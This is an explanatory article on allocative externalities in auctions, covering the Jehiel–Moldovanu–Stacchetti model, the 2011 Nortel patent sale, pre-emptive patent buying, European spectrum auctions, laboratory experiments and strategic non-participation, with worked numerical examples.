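# Allocative externalities: when who acquires an asset harms or benefits those who do not

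## What it means for a sale to harm those who do not buy

An allocative externality is a gain or loss that someone experiences because of who ends up with an asset, regardless of what anyone paid for it. A manufacturer loses profit when a competitor buys a cost-saving patent, and a country may be less safe once its neighbour has bought missiles. Economists study such effects mostly through auctions, which they define broadly as any set of announced rules that uses bids to determine who gets the asset and what each bidder pays. Philippe Jehiel, Benny Moldovanu and Ennio Stacchetti developed the theory of auctions with allocative externalities in the 1990s.

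A 2011 auction had most of the features of a sale that harms those who do not buy. Nortel, a bankrupt telecommunications company, put about 6,000 patents up for sale, and Google made the opening offer of $900 million. Elmer-DeWitt (2011), in *Consortium led by Apple buys Nortel’s patents for $4.5 billion*, reported that Google seemed to want the patents to protect Android, its phone operating system, which was already the subject of 45 infringement suits. Google's competitors wanted them too. According to *Ericsson Part of Winning 'Rockstar Consortium' at Nortel Patent Auction*, a notice from Paul, Weiss, the law firm that advised Ericsson, the bidding ran to 19 rounds over four days. Apple first bid separately, then joined a consortium of Microsoft, Research In Motion (the maker of the BlackBerry), Sony, Ericsson and EMC. The consortium won at a price of $4.5 billion, beating Google, which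 had teamed up with Intel.

Google bought none of the patents in 2011, but it was later sued over them and helped to pay for their release. The consortium that had bought them, by then called Rockstar, sued Google and others for infringement. In December 2014 it agreed to sell some 4,000 of the patents for $900 million to RPX, a firm that manages patent risk for its clients (Davis, 2014). RPX (2014) named Google among the more than 30 companies that made licence payments. When the purchase closed, RPX (2015) announced the end of eight suits against 16 companies.

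How much of the $4.5 billion, then, was the buyers' own use for the patents, and how much was the price of keeping them from someone else? The resale price doesn't settle it, since Rockstar's owners had already taken about 2,000 patents for themselves and three and a half years had gone by. What does seem clear is that the losers' position depended on the winner's name. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of the Department of Justice’s Antitrust Division*, issued in February 2012, has the reasoning. Research In Motion and Microsoft had about 15 and 6 percent of American smartphone subscribers, too few for either to win back in new customers what it would forgo in royalties by blocking rivals. Apple, with about 30 percent, would probably gain a good deal if it could exclude Android phones or make them dearer. Google could gain in the same way from patents it might use against Apple.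 (The division still judged that the sale was unlikely to lessen competition substantially, and closed its investigation.)

### Own value, harm and joint value

The standard model comes from *How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons* (Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti, 1996), which opens with the nuclear arsenal that Ukraine inherited from the Soviet Union. One seller owns one asset, and there are *n* possible buyers. All payoffs are gains or losses relative to the status quo, in which the seller keeps the asset and nobody pays.

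Agent *i*'s own value, v_i, is what *i* gains from holding the asset. If *i* buys at price *p*, its payoff is v_i − p. The harm d_ij is what agent *j* loses if agent *i* acquires the asset. The harm matrix lists these harms, with one row for each possible acquirer and one column for each sufferer. An entry is negative if *j* benefits, as neighbours may when one of them builds something all can use. Agent *j*'s worst harm, D_j, is the largest harm it could suffer from anyone else's acquisition. The externality is identity-dependent if the entries differ according to who acquires and who suffers. A harm to the seller can be included by subtracting it from the seller's receipts. Jehiel and colleagues leave it out only because the interesting behaviour comes from the buyers.

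Some harms are direct, such as pollution from a plant that the buyer will run. Others sum up the outcome of a later contest. Kodritsch (2011), in the lecture slides *Mechanism Design in the Presence of Externalities*, calls the first kind non-strategic, as in the choice of a football World Cup host, and the second strategic, as with a neighbour's nuclear bomb. For competing firms, the asset's value and the strategic harm are both differences in profit. Firm *i*'s value, v_i, is its profit with the asset minus its status quo profit, and the harm to firm *j*, d_ij, is *j*'s status quo profit minus its profit once *i* has the asset.

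The joint value of a sale to *i* is v_i minus the harms to everybody else. Prices cancel out because the seller receives whatever the buyer pays. The status quo has a joint value of zero, and an outcome is efficient if no other outcome has a higher joint value. In an ordinary auction the efficient winner is whoever values the asset most, but here a sale to that buyer may harm others so much that it is more efficient to leave the asset with the seller.

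### Three effects that look similar

Buyers can affect one another through what they know. Jehiel and Moldovanu's later survey, *Allocative and Informational Externalities in Auctions and Related Mechanisms* (2005), distinguishes this informational externality from the allocative kind. Suppose each agent has a private signal, a piece of information that only it has. The externality is allocative if an agent's payoff depends on its own signal and on the whole allocation (who got what). It is informational if the payoff depends on other agents' signals as well as its own, but only on what the agent itself receives. A bidder for an oil tract faces an informational externality if seeing a competitor's geological survey would change its estimate of the tract's value, even if it doesn't care who ends up drilling.

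Real sales often involve both allocative and informational externalities. When European governments allocated licences for third-generation mobile networks, a firm's expected profit depended on which competitors also held licences and on those competitors' costs, which the competitors knew better than the firm did.

A financial externality arises when an agent cares what others pay. A firm might be glad to see a rival overpay and run short of cash. The harm d_ij, by contrast, does not depend on what the winner paid. Jehiel and Moldovanu set financial externalities aside.

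Harm can also depend only on how many competitors acquire an asset. If ten identical firms make the same product and four of them license a better process, the harm to the other six is the same whichever four hold licenses. Economists studied this anonymous kind of allocative externality first.

### From patent licensing to identity

Economists were analysing harm to non-buyers in patent markets well before 1996. In 1982 Richard Gilbert and David Newbery argued that a monopolist may patent an invention only to keep a newcomer out. *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"* summarises their thesis as a claim that the patent system can lead a monopolist who is bad at research to outspend better potential rivals. The result depends on how certain the race is. In *Uncertain innovation and the persistence of monopoly*, Reinganum (1984) replied that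 when innovation is uncertain, the incumbent wins the patent less than half the time. Both analyses had two parties, the incumbent and the entrant, so a firm that lost knew who had won.

Katz and Shapiro (1986), in *How to License Intangible Property*, modelled a research laboratory that sells licences to several competing firms. Each firm's demand for a licence depends on who else is buying, so posting a price and letting any firm buy is not the laboratory's most profitable method. They also found that a firm outside a research joint venture is worse off because the innovation exists. Kamien and Tauman (1986), in *Fees Versus Royalties and the Private Value of a Patent*, compared a fixed fee with a royalty on each unit sold, also for an inventor selling to competing firms. Both papers treated the buyers as identical, so the harm to a firm without a licence did not depend on which of its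 rivals had one. Katz and Shapiro (1985), in *On the Licensing of Innovations*, had allowed firms to differ, but considered only two firms.

When three unequal firms compete for an asset, the harm to a firm that doesn't get it depends on which rival does. With only two firms, or with identical ones, this question doesn't arise. Jehiel and Moldovanu (1996), in *Strategic Nonparticipation*, mention one earlier exception to the focus on these simpler cases, Katherine Rockett's 1990 work on incumbents that choose their competition. She studied Du Pont, which licensed its cellophane process to Olin Industries in 1947. An antitrust suit was one motive, but Du Pont also seems to have wanted to deter Dow Chemical, a far more dangerous competitor. Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti built this into a general theory by letting every entry in the harm matrix be different.

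### A patent and three firms

Jehiel and Moldovanu give the example of a market with three firms. Suppose the firms sell the same product and compete in quantities, so each chooses its output taking the others' output as given. The price is 100 minus total output. Firms 1 and 2 can make a unit for 40, and firm 3 can make one for 55. An outside inventor owns a patent that would cut firm 3's cost per unit to 50 but would not help the other two, which already have better technology.

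Take a firm with unit cost *c* that sells *q* units at price *P*. It earns (P − c)q, and each extra unit it sells lowers the price by 1 on all its units, so it expands until the margin P − c equals *q*. Output therefore equals the margin, and profit is the margin squared. Adding up the three outputs and substituting into the price rule gives

P = (100 + sum of the three unit costs) / 4.

In the status quo the costs sum to 135 and the price is 58.75. Firms 1 and 2 each sell 18.75 units and earn 351.6, while firm 3 sells 3.75 units and earns 14.1. If firm 3 gets the patent, the costs sum to 130 and the price falls to 57.50. Firm 3 doubles its output to 7.5 units and earns 56.3. Firms 1 and 2 each cut their output to 17.5 units and earn 306.3.

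So v_3 is 42.2, and d_31 and d_32 are 45.3 each. All other own values and harms are zero, because the patent is useless to firms 1 and 2 and nothing changes if one of them buys it and leaves it unused.

| Who acquires the patent | Firm 1 | Firm 2 | Firm 3 | Joint value | Consumers | Joint value plus consumers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Firm 1 or firm 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
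| Firm 3 | −45.3 | −45.3 | +42.2 | −48.4 | +52.3 | +3.9 |

Firm 3 is the only firm that can use the patent, but selling it to firm 3 reduces the firms' joint value by 48.4. No sale gives a higher joint value than leaving the patent with the inventor, and selling it to firm 1 or 2, which would leave it idle, gives the same joint value. Firm 3's gain would exceed its competitors' combined loss only if the patent lowered its cost below about 35.9, which is less than its competitors' cost.

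### Whose gains count

The sale to firm 3 also affects the people who buy the product, who gain when the price falls from 58.75 to 57.50. The usual measure of their gain is the change in consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers would have been willing to pay and what they do pay, which here is half the square of total output. Output rises from 41.25 to 42.5 units, so consumer surplus rises from 850.8 to 903.1, a gain of 52.3. Including this gain changes the result of the sale from a loss of 48.4 to a gain of 3.9.

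The net gain is small because the patent lowers firm 3's costs but also shifts production to it from lower-cost firms. Firm 3 saves 5 on each of the 3.75 units it was already making, or 18.75 in all. It also takes over 2.5 units that its rivals made at a cost of 40 each and makes them at 50, which wastes 25. Consumers get 1.25 extra units, each worth about 8.1 more than it costs to make, which adds 10.2. If the patent had cut firm 3's cost only to 52, the waste would have outweighed the benefits. Consumers would have gained 31.2 and the firms would have lost 33.2, leaving society 2.0 worse off.

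*Choosing a Licensee from Heterogeneous Rivals* (Creane, Ko and Konishi, 2012) studies a firm that licenses its technology to a competitor. It draws on a 1988 result by Lahiri and Ono that a small cost reduction at a sufficiently inefficient firm lowers total welfare even though consumers gain. Creane and colleagues conclude that a licence can profit both of its parties and still leave society worse off, provided there are more than two firms and they differ in efficiency. Earlier papers had found that profitable licensing never reduces welfare when there are only two firms or when all firms are identical. Models that assume identical firms therefore leave out both the effect of who gets the licence and this conflict between private profit and total welfare.

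Whether an outcome is efficient therefore depends on whose gains and losses are counted. Jehiel and colleagues say in a footnote that they define efficiency as the greatest total value for the involved parties, which are the seller and the possible buyers. That definition is sensible for studying what those parties will agree to or pay for, but it is a poor one for a regulator, and some sellers wouldn't accept it either. Jehiel and Moldovanu remark in the survey that the governments selling mobile licences also cared about consumers, and so about how many licences went to new entrants. In the patent example, an outcome that is efficient when only the industry is counted leaves the public 52.3 worse off.

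### What the model takes for granted

In the model, one agent ends up with a single indivisible unit. Jehiel and colleagues call this a limitation of their analysis. The Nortel sale does not fit this setup well, since six companies bought together and more than 30 later held licences. When several agents can hold the asset, a loser's harm depends on the whole set of holders, so a single matrix cannot describe it.

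The model assumes that the harms are fixed and that nobody can contract over them. In the example, each competitor loses 45.3 if firm 3 buys the patent and then chooses its output freely. If firm 3 could bind itself to go on making only 3.75 units, it would still save 18.75, firms 1 and 2 would lose nothing, and the sale would be efficient among the firms. Jehiel and colleagues rule this out, arguing that a promise about output or prices made for the benefit of third parties is prone to renegotiation. Firm 3 would be tempted to make more, because with its competitors' output unchanged it would earn most by making 6.25 units. But the assumption looks too strong for some assets. The U.S. Department of Justice became less concerned about the Nortel patents partly because Apple and Microsoft publicly committed not to use patents essential to industry standards to keep competitors' products off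 the market. The department thought this promise to limit harm after the purchase would be worth something if they kept it.

Nobody can avoid the harm by staying away, or as Jehiel and colleagues put it, buyers cannot "escape to the moon". In most auction theory, a person who declines to bid gets a fixed payoff, usually zero. When a sale harms those who do not buy, that payoff, called the outside option, depends on what happens among the others. If Google had walked out of the Nortel auction in the first round, Rockstar would still have owned the patents.

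The seller cannot dump the asset on an unwilling agent or collect money from one who refuses to take part. Kodritsch states the first restriction as a rule that the seller can give the asset only to participants. The rule hardly matters for a patent, because an owner can ignore a patent it doesn't want, but it matters for assets that are a burden to hold. Jehiel and Moldovanu contrast their market with the "garbage game" that Shapley and Shubik analysed in 1969, in which players may leave their rubbish with one another. If dumping were allowed, a seller could threaten an agent with the asset itself. Because it isn't, the worst the seller can do to an agent who stays away is to let the competitor whose ownership would hurt that agent most have the asset.

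## What bidders will pay when they fear a rival's win

In an ordinary auction a bidder who loses gets nothing, so the most it should pay is its own value. When a rival's win would hurt, losing is worse than nothing, and a bidder should pay more to avoid it. Suppose agent *i* expects agent *j* to get the asset if *i* does not. Winning at price *p* gives *i* a payoff of v_i − p, and losing gives it −d_ji. So *i* does better by winning at any price below

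v_i + d_ji,

which is its own value plus the harm it would suffer from *j*. If it expects another rival, *k*, to win instead, its limit is v_i + d_ki, and if it expects the seller to keep the asset, its limit is only v_i. In the three-firm patent example, firm 1 would pay nothing for a patent that nobody else wanted, but up to 45.3 to keep it from firm 3.

For this reason, Jehiel and Moldovanu write in their survey that the notion of value is not well defined in such an auction. An agent's limit can fall anywhere from v_i to v_i + D_i, depending on whom it expects to win. That depends on the other agents' bids, which in turn depend on their expectations. The problem arises even though the basic model assumes complete information, so that every agent knows every own value and every harm and can be wrong only about what the others will do.

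### Two bidders

With two bidders, each has only one rival to fear, so each has a single limit on what it will pay. Suppose firm A values the asset at 10 and would lose 9 if B got it, while firm B values it at 14 and would lose 2 if A got it. A's limit is 10 + 9 = 19 and B's is 14 + 2 = 16. A wins and pays about 16, even though B values the asset more. A ends up 6 worse off than before the sale, but it would have lost 9 if B had won.

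In a sealed-bid first-price auction, each bidder submits one bid and the highest bidder pays what it bid. Jehiel and Moldovanu prove that the bidder with the higher limit wins in every equilibrium, meaning every set of bids in which no bidder could do better by changing only its own. The winner pays at least the loser's limit, and exactly that if neither firm makes a bid that could never benefit it.

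The right firm also wins if the choice is only between the two. A sale to A has a joint value of 10 − 2 = 8, compared with 14 − 9 = 5 for a sale to B. The firm willing to bid more is always the one whose win has the higher joint value, because v_A + d_BA exceeds v_B + d_AB exactly when v_A − d_AB exceeds v_B − d_BA. But the bidding doesn't settle whether there should be a sale at all. If both firms valued the asset at 10 and each would lose 16 from the other's win, each would bid up to 26, and the sale would have a joint value of −6. Both would be better off if the seller kept the asset, but neither can bring that about by bidding less.

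### Three bidders and two outcomes

Adding a third bidder can make it uncertain who will win. Jehiel and Moldovanu show this with an example, given here in numbers. Three firms each value the asset at 10. Firms 1 and 2 are close competitors, and each would lose 6 if the other won and 2 if firm 3 won. Firm 3 would lose 4 if either of them won.

Firm 3's limit is 14, whichever competitor it expects to win. Firms 1 and 2 each have a limit of 16 if they expect the other to win and 12 if they expect firm 3 to win. Bids are in whole cents, and a lottery breaks ties.

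In one equilibrium, firms 1 and 2 both bid 15.99 and firm 3 bids 13.99. The lottery picks firm 1 or firm 2, and the winner's payoff is −5.99 while the other's is −6. Neither can do better by changing its bid. Raising it to 16 would win for certain but give −6, and lowering it would also give −6. Firm 3 loses 4, and would lose 6 if it bid 16 to win.

In the other equilibrium, firms 1 and 2 both bid 12 and firm 3 bids 12.01. Firm 3 wins and loses 2.01. If it bid less than 12, firm 1 or firm 2 would win and firm 3 would lose 4. Firms 1 and 2 each lose 2 when firm 3 wins, and either would lose 2.02 if it outbid firm 3 by a cent.

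| | Firm 1 or 2 wins at about 16 | Firm 3 wins at about 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 | −6 | −2 |
| Firm 2 | −6 | −2 |
| Firm 3 | −4 | −2 |
| Seller | +16 | +12 |
| Joint value | 0 | 6 |

Without externalities, different equilibria can have different prices, but the agent with the highest own value always wins. Here the winner depends on what firms 1 and 2 believe about each other, and either belief is self-confirming. An efficient equilibrium exists, but the auction won't reach it if the firms hold the beliefs that support the inefficient one. The inefficient kind of equilibrium is always possible in some form. Jehiel and Moldovanu's existence proof constructs one by finding the agent who would pay the most to win rather than let a particular rival win, and having those two bid against each other.

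Firm 1 knows exactly what the asset is worth and still pays 16, which is 6 more than that, because bidding less would leave it no better off. This differs from the winner's curse, in which a bidder wins because it overestimated the asset's worth.

The sealed-bid rules don't determine which of the two outcomes occurs, but there are reasons to expect the cheaper one. All three firms prefer it, and only the seller prefers the race. A firm in the race also has almost nothing to lose by giving up, since it ends up about 6 worse off whether it wins or not. If firm 1 bids 12 and firm 2 bids 15.99, holding back costs firm 1 half a cent on average. If firm 2 holds back too, firm 1 saves about 4. The argument isn't conclusive, though. If firm 1 suspects that firm 2 has bid something in between, such as 13, it wants to bid 13.01, and firm 2 may have the same suspicion.

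An open auction with a rising price would remove much of this doubt. Suppose the price has reached 13 and all three firms are still in. If firm 1 leaves, firm 2 has only firm 3 to fear, so its limit is 12 and it leaves at once. Firm 3 wins and firm 1 loses 2. If firms 1 and 2 both stay, firm 3 leaves at 14 and the other two bid the price up to 16. Firms 1 and 2 should therefore both leave, and it does no harm if they leave at the same moment.

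A takeover battle of the early 1990s resembled the cheaper outcome. BSN, a French food group, and Italy's Agnelli group, the owner of Fiat, fought for months over the mineral water company Source Perrier. BSN then proposed a deal that would give control to Nestlé, itself a powerful competitor. Jehiel and Moldovanu quote *The Economist*'s explanation that BSN's boss feared the Agnellis more than he feared Nestlé.

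### Buying to keep a newcomer out

The best-known case of paying to avoid harm has two bidders, a monopolist and a newcomer. The monopolist makes its product for 40 a unit in a market where the price is 100 minus total output, so it sells 30 units at 70 and earns 900. A patent on a second, equally good process then comes up for sale. If the newcomer buys it, the two firms will each sell 20 units at a price of 60 and earn 400.

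The newcomer will pay up to 400 for the patent. The monopolist has no use for it, but would pay up to 500 to prevent the newcomer's entry, which would cost it that much. It therefore buys the patent for about 400 and leaves it unused. Gilbert and Newbery described this pre-emptive buying in 1982, and it is why they expected monopolies to persist. The monopolist will outbid the newcomer whenever one firm alone earns more than two competing firms earn together, here 900 against 800. This is usually the case, because a monopolist could always copy what two competitors would do and can generally do better.

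The newcomer's entry would reduce the firms' joint value by 100, so the outcome is efficient among the bidders. But consumers, who did not bid, would have gained 350 from the lower price. If their gain counts, it would have been more efficient for the newcomer to win the patent.

How far this carries over to research varies with how the race is modelled. Fudenberg, Gilbert, Stiglitz and Tirole, in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, describe Gilbert and Newbery's model as a deterministic race, in which a tiny advantage lets the leader pre-empt its rival and still act as a monopolist. In other models a firm's past research has no effect on its chance of a discovery today, so no firm can pull ahead and pre-emption is impossible. Reinganum's finding that the incumbent wins less than half the time depends on uncertainty about who will succeed. An auction of an existing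 patent is closer to the deterministic race, because the highest bidder is certain to get it.

Another objection, from Stephen Salant's *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, is that their conclusion depends on nobody being able to transfer the patent afterwards. In the example, a newcomer that won the patent could offer to sell it to the monopolist, which would pay up to 500 to be rid of the threat. If they would settle on 450, the patent is worth 450 to the newcomer, and the monopolist has no reason to pay more than that now because it can buy the patent later for 450. Their limits are then equal, so the monopolist has no advantage in the bidding. If they competed through research instead, the better researcher could win. The monopoly would survive whoever won, since the monopolist would end up with the patent.

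With two incumbents, neither may want to be the one who pays. Suppose a newcomer would pay 10 for a licence and its entry would cost each incumbent 15. Either incumbent would pay 10 to keep the newcomer out, but each would rather the other did it. If both hold back, the newcomer sometimes gets in. If the government sells two licences instead of one, each incumbent can buy one for 10, and neither can rely on the other to keep the newcomer out alone. Hoppe, Jehiel and Moldovanu (2004), in *License Auctions and Market Structure*, conclude that auctioning more licences need not make the market more competitive. Even with two licences, the newcomer may get in, because the incumbents may both accept entry.

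### Selling a concentrated market

With allocative externalities, a firm may bid more for an asset because it expects to face fewer competitors and charge its customers more. The auction that raises the most money therefore may not do the most good, though governments have often assumed that it does because the highest bidders will make the best use of the asset.

Jehiel and Moldovanu show how this can happen when the auction determines how many firms will operate. Five identical firms bid for four identical blocks of radio spectrum, which all sell at the same price. A firm needs one block to operate and may buy two. The outcome depends on how much a firm earns with one or two blocks in a market of two or three firms.

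Suppose a firm earns 20 with one block in a market of three firms, and 50 with two blocks in a market of two. Moving from the first position to the second gains the firm 30. To do so, it must take a block from a competitor that would earn 20 with it, so it can outbid that competitor. The auction ends with two firms holding two blocks each. Each block sells for 20, the most any loser would pay for a single block, and the government collects 80.

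If the government had instead insisted on three licences, one of them with two blocks, it would probably have earned less. Suppose the firm with two blocks would earn 26 in a market of three. The licences are then worth 20, 20 and 26, so the auction can raise at most 66. The flexible auction raises 14 more, but it leaves customers with two networks instead of three. Jehiel and Moldovanu think the flexible format is still likely to be better if extra capacity affects profits more than the number of competitors does. At the extreme, selling a single monopoly licence tends to raise the most money, while firms that expect competition to eliminate their profits will pay nothing for their licences.

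The German sale of third-generation (UMTS) mobile licences inspired the example. It was one of a series of national auctions and administrative selections through which European governments issued these licences around 2000. Klemperer (2004), in *Auctions*, puts the scale of the auctions at a hundred billion dollars. In Germany the bidding determined the number of networks. The government offered twelve blocks and let each winner take two or three, so there could have been four, five or six winners. These rules gave the larger bidders a reason to try for a more concentrated market, but six firms won two blocks each, the least concentrated outcome possible.

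Firms in these auctions must have found it hard to judge how much to pay to keep a licence from a competitor. A firm generally could not hold more than one licence in a country, but licences in different countries were worth more together, because a firm with a continental network could offer seamless service and bargain harder with equipment makers. So the harm from losing a German licence to a competitor depended partly on which licences that competitor held in other countries, and governments were selling one country at a time. Jehiel and Moldovanu's *The European UMTS/IMT-2000 Licence Auctions* compares the results with a model in which the expected market structure largely determines what firms will pay. It points out that market structure also affects consumers, who do not bid. The same problem arises with airport landing slots and with rights to transmit gas and electricity, as Jehiel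 and Moldovanu (2003) note in *An economic perspective on auctions*.

### How people bid in the laboratory

In an experiment the researcher sets the harms and can therefore compare the bids with equilibrium bids. The experiments below differ from the basic model only in that each bidder knew its own value but not the others'.

In *Theoretical and Experimental Analysis of Auctions with Negative Externalities* (2012), Hu, Kagel and colleagues auctioned a single item among groups of three bidders, one "entrant" and two "regulars". Each bidder had a random value for the item between 0 and 100, and both regulars lost 70 if the entrant won. The experiment had 120 subjects in eight sessions of 25 paid rounds each. Three sessions used a clock auction, in which the price rises until one bidder is left and everyone sees who drops out. Three used a first-price sealed-bid auction, and two control sessions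 used the sealed-bid format without the loss.

In the equilibrium of the clock auction, the weaker regular should drop out early while both are still in, and let the other compete with the entrant. A regular with a value of 80 should drop out at 60, and one with a value of 50 or less should try to drop out immediately. The remaining regular should then stay in until the price reaches its own value plus 70. In the sealed-bid auction, neither regular can see whether the other is trying to outbid the entrant, so both should bid more aggressively than the entrant does.

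The subjects bid roughly as the equilibrium predicts. In the clock auctions many regulars left early, though fewer than predicted. Those who stayed dropped out close to their value plus 70 when the remaining rival was an entrant, and close to their value when it was another regular. In the sealed-bid auctions regulars outbid entrants with similar values, and entrants bid more than they would have without the externality. The sealed-bid auctions raised more revenue and entrants won them more often, but the clock auctions were more efficient. The main departure from equilibrium was that many entrants in the clock auctions kept bidding above their own value, which Hu and colleagues relate to spite.

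They count an auction as efficient if the item goes to the bidder with the highest value, after adding 70 to each regular's value. But an entrant's win costs the regulars 140 in total, and no entrant's value was above 100, so the joint value of selling to an entrant was always negative. Judged by joint value, every entrant's win was inefficient. The clock auction still does well by this standard, because in equilibrium an entrant can win only if its value is more than 70 above the stronger regular's, which happens in about one draw in a hundred.

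### When one incumbent can't do it alone

In *Demand Reduction and Preemptive Bidding in Multi-Unit License Auctions* (Goeree, Offerman and Sloof, 2004), groups of two incumbents and one entrant bid for six identical licences, and each bidder could buy at most three. If the entrant won any licences, each incumbent lost a fixed amount, which was 0, 50 or 100 points depending on the session. The incumbents could keep the entrant out only if each bought three licences.

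The subjects were 144 students at the University of Amsterdam. They were divided into 48 groups, each of which played 15 rounds and then one more at ten times the stakes. Half the groups used an ascending auction, in which bidders reduced the number of licences they wanted as the price rose. The other half submitted sealed bids and paid what they had bid for each licence they won.

The ascending auction has two equilibria. In the pre-emptive one, the incumbents bid for three licences each and go above their own values to exclude the entrant. In the other, called demand reduction, all three bidders ask for only two licences each and get them for nothing. Demand reduction is an equilibrium however much the entrant's win would harm the incumbents, because if the other two bidders each ask for two licences, an incumbent can't keep the entrant out and so has no reason to drive up the price by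 asking for a third.

| Harm to each incumbent | Revenue, ascending | Revenue, sealed | Entrant bought a licence, ascending | Entrant bought a licence, sealed | Efficiency counting harms, ascending | Efficiency counting harms, sealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 39.6 | 151.9 | – | – | 85.6% | 95.5% |
| 50 | 93.0 | 182.3 | 83.6% | 81.3% | 73.5% | 82.8% |
| 100 | 102.0 | 196.4 | 82.8% | 85.2% | 45.5% | 50.5% |

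The fear of entry raised the seller's revenue in both formats, though most of the increase came with the first 50 points of harm. The sealed-bid auction earned far more in every case. Its advantage in efficiency was statistically significant with no harm and with a harm of 50, but not with a harm of 100. If the incumbents in the ascending auctions had always played the pre-emptive equilibrium, revenue with a harm of 100 would have been 234 and the entrant would have got in 46.1 percent of the time, rather than the 82.8 percent observed.

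Goeree and colleagues also sorted the ascending auctions by how the bidders behaved. With a harm of 100, they classed 30.3 percent as demand reduction and 20.4 percent as pre-emption. In another 18.9 percent, both incumbents started by bidding for three licences but gave up when the entrant didn't leave at a low price. One reduced its demand, and the other usually followed because it could no longer prevent the harm. Many of the remaining auctions fitted none of these patterns.

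Which equilibrium the incumbents reached seems to have depended on how much they wanted the licences for themselves. With a harm of 50, they mostly chose pre-emption if both had values of at least 60. With a harm of 100, values above 40 were enough. This makes sense if people dislike losses, because an incumbent that bids above its own value can end up with three overpriced licences and still suffer the harm if its partner quits.

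The sealed bids departed from equilibrium when values were low. In equilibrium, an incumbent with no use for a licence would bid about 8 when the harm was 50 and about 17 when it was 100, but incumbents with low values were unwilling to bid more than their values. Among all bidders with values below 50, the average bid was 11.7 without any harm, 13.4 with a harm of 50 and 13.0 with a harm of 100, so the harm made almost no difference to their bids. Among incumbents with values above 50, the average bid rose from 29.3 without any harm to 38.7 with a harm of 100.

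Open auctions were the more efficient format in one experiment and the less efficient in the other. The likely reason is that a single regular could keep the entrant out in the first experiment but not in the second. Seeing a partner drop out therefore made it clear who had to fight the entrant in the first, but showed that fighting was pointless in the second. An open format helps bidders coordinate, but whether they coordinate on fighting or giving up depends on whether one of them can prevent the harm alone.

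Kim, Kim and Park tested two bidders whose payoffs depended on whether a third bidder won. When the third bidder's win would harm both, one of them has to outbid it, and each may free ride by leaving that to the other. When its win would benefit both, they have to coordinate on holding back. Failures to coordinate were more frequent than free riding, which the researchers take to suggest that people react more strongly to the prospect of harm than of benefit.

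Field evidence is harder to interpret. Klemperer (2002) describes a clear case of demand reduction in an earlier German spectrum auction, where T-Mobil and Mannesmann divided ten blocks equally after two rounds, at the same low price. A reserve price would have limited the seller's loss, but as Goeree and colleagues note, most governments in the third-generation auctions set none or a very low one. Pre-emption is harder to identify, because a high bid, like the one for Nortel's patents, reflects the sum of the asset's value to the bidder and the harm it fears from a rival's win. To separate the two, an economist would need to see how the same firm bids when the feared rival is absent, or estimate from later profits what the rival's win would have cost it.

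## When staying out of the auction is the better choice

In an ordinary auction, it makes no difference whether a bidder with no hope of winning bids zero or stays at home. Jehiel and Moldovanu point out in their survey that the choice can matter when bidders care who wins. A bidder's presence can change how much the others will pay, and so who gets the asset and at what price. In strategic non-participation, an agent stays away because it expects to do better that way, even though it will still suffer whatever harm the sale causes.

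In *Strategic Nonparticipation*, Jehiel and Moldovanu model the choice to stay out as a two-stage game. Potential buyers first decide simultaneously whether to enter. Everyone then learns who has entered, and the entrants bid in a sealed-bid first-price auction. Jehiel and Moldovanu look for equilibria in which the bids would be in equilibrium for every possible set of entrants. An agent deciding whether to enter can therefore work out what would happen either way, and cannot be deterred by the prospect of bids that nobody would want to make.

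### A winner that should have stayed away

Suppose three firms each value an asset at 10, and the harms are as follows.

| Who acquires the asset | Harm to firm 1 | Harm to firm 2 | Harm to firm 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 | – | 2 | 8 |
| Firm 2 | 5 | – | 1 |
| Firm 3 | 9 | 4 | – |

Firms 1 and 3 are the fiercest competitors. If all three firms enter, firm 3 will pay up to 18 to keep the asset from firm 1, and firm 1 will pay up to 19 to keep it from firm 3. Firm 2 will pay at most 14. Firm 1 therefore wins at a price of about 18 and ends up 8 worse off than before the sale.

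If firm 1 stays out, firm 3's only rival is firm 2, and firm 3 would lose just 1 if firm 2 won. The most firm 3 will pay therefore falls from 18 to 11. Firm 2 still wants to keep the asset from firm 3 and will pay up to 14, so it wins at about 11. Firm 1 loses 5 instead of 8.

| | All three enter | Firm 1 stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Winner and price | Firm 1, about 18 | Firm 2, about 11 |
| Firm 1 | −8 | −5 |
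| Firm 2 | −2 | −1 |
| Firm 3 | −8 | −1 |
| Seller | +18 | +11 |
| Joint value | 0 | 4 |

Firm 1 can't get the same result by entering and bidding zero. If firm 2 were about to win at 11, firm 1 would rather bid slightly more than lose 5. Firm 3 knows this and would bid up to 18 to stop firm 1, which would then have to outbid firm 3. Firm 1 can avoid this bidding contest only by making itself unable to bid.

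Here firm 1's absence benefits everyone except the seller, but with different harms the same behaviour can reduce the joint value. Firm 1 may also not be the one to stay away. In another equilibrium, firm 3 stays out because it would lose 8 from firm 1's win whether or not it entered, and firm 1 wins at about 12. The theory rules out only the case in which all three firms are sure to enter.

### A loser that frightens the winner

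A firm that expects to lose can also harm itself by entering the auction. Suppose the two largest harms are still 9 and 8, but firm 1 would lose only 1 if firm 2 won. Firm 2 would lose 4 if firm 1 won and 2 if firm 3 won, and firm 3 would lose 5 if firm 2 won. If all three firms bid, firm 1 again wins at a price of about 18, and firm 3 loses 8.

Firm 1 pays that much only because firm 3 might otherwise win. If firm 3 stays out, firm 1 will pay no more than 11 to keep the asset from firm 2, while firm 2 will pay up to 14 to keep it from firm 1. Firm 2 wins, and firm 3 loses 5 instead of 8.

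This works only if firm 2 enters. In another equilibrium, firm 2 stays out and firm 1 beats firm 3. Firm 3 can't do better by leaving, since firm 1 would then have no competition. Jehiel and Moldovanu know of no general argument for expecting one equilibrium rather than the other.

The option to stay out also undermines the race in the earlier three-bidder example, where firms 1 and 2 bid each other up to 16. If firm 1 expected all three firms to enter and the race to follow, it would do better to stay out and let firm 3 win.

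### Leaving a competitor to block the patent

In the patent example, the patent is worth 42.2 to firm 3, but firm 3's use of it would cost each of the other two firms 45.3. Firms 1 and 2 would each pay 42.2 to block the sale, but each would much rather the other did. If all three firms enter and firm 1 buys the patent, firm 1 loses 42.2 and firm 2 loses nothing. Firm 1 would have done better to stay out, because firm 2 would then have been the only firm able to stop firm 3 and would have bought the patent. The same is true of firm 2 if it is the buyer, so there is no equilibrium in which all three are sure to enter.

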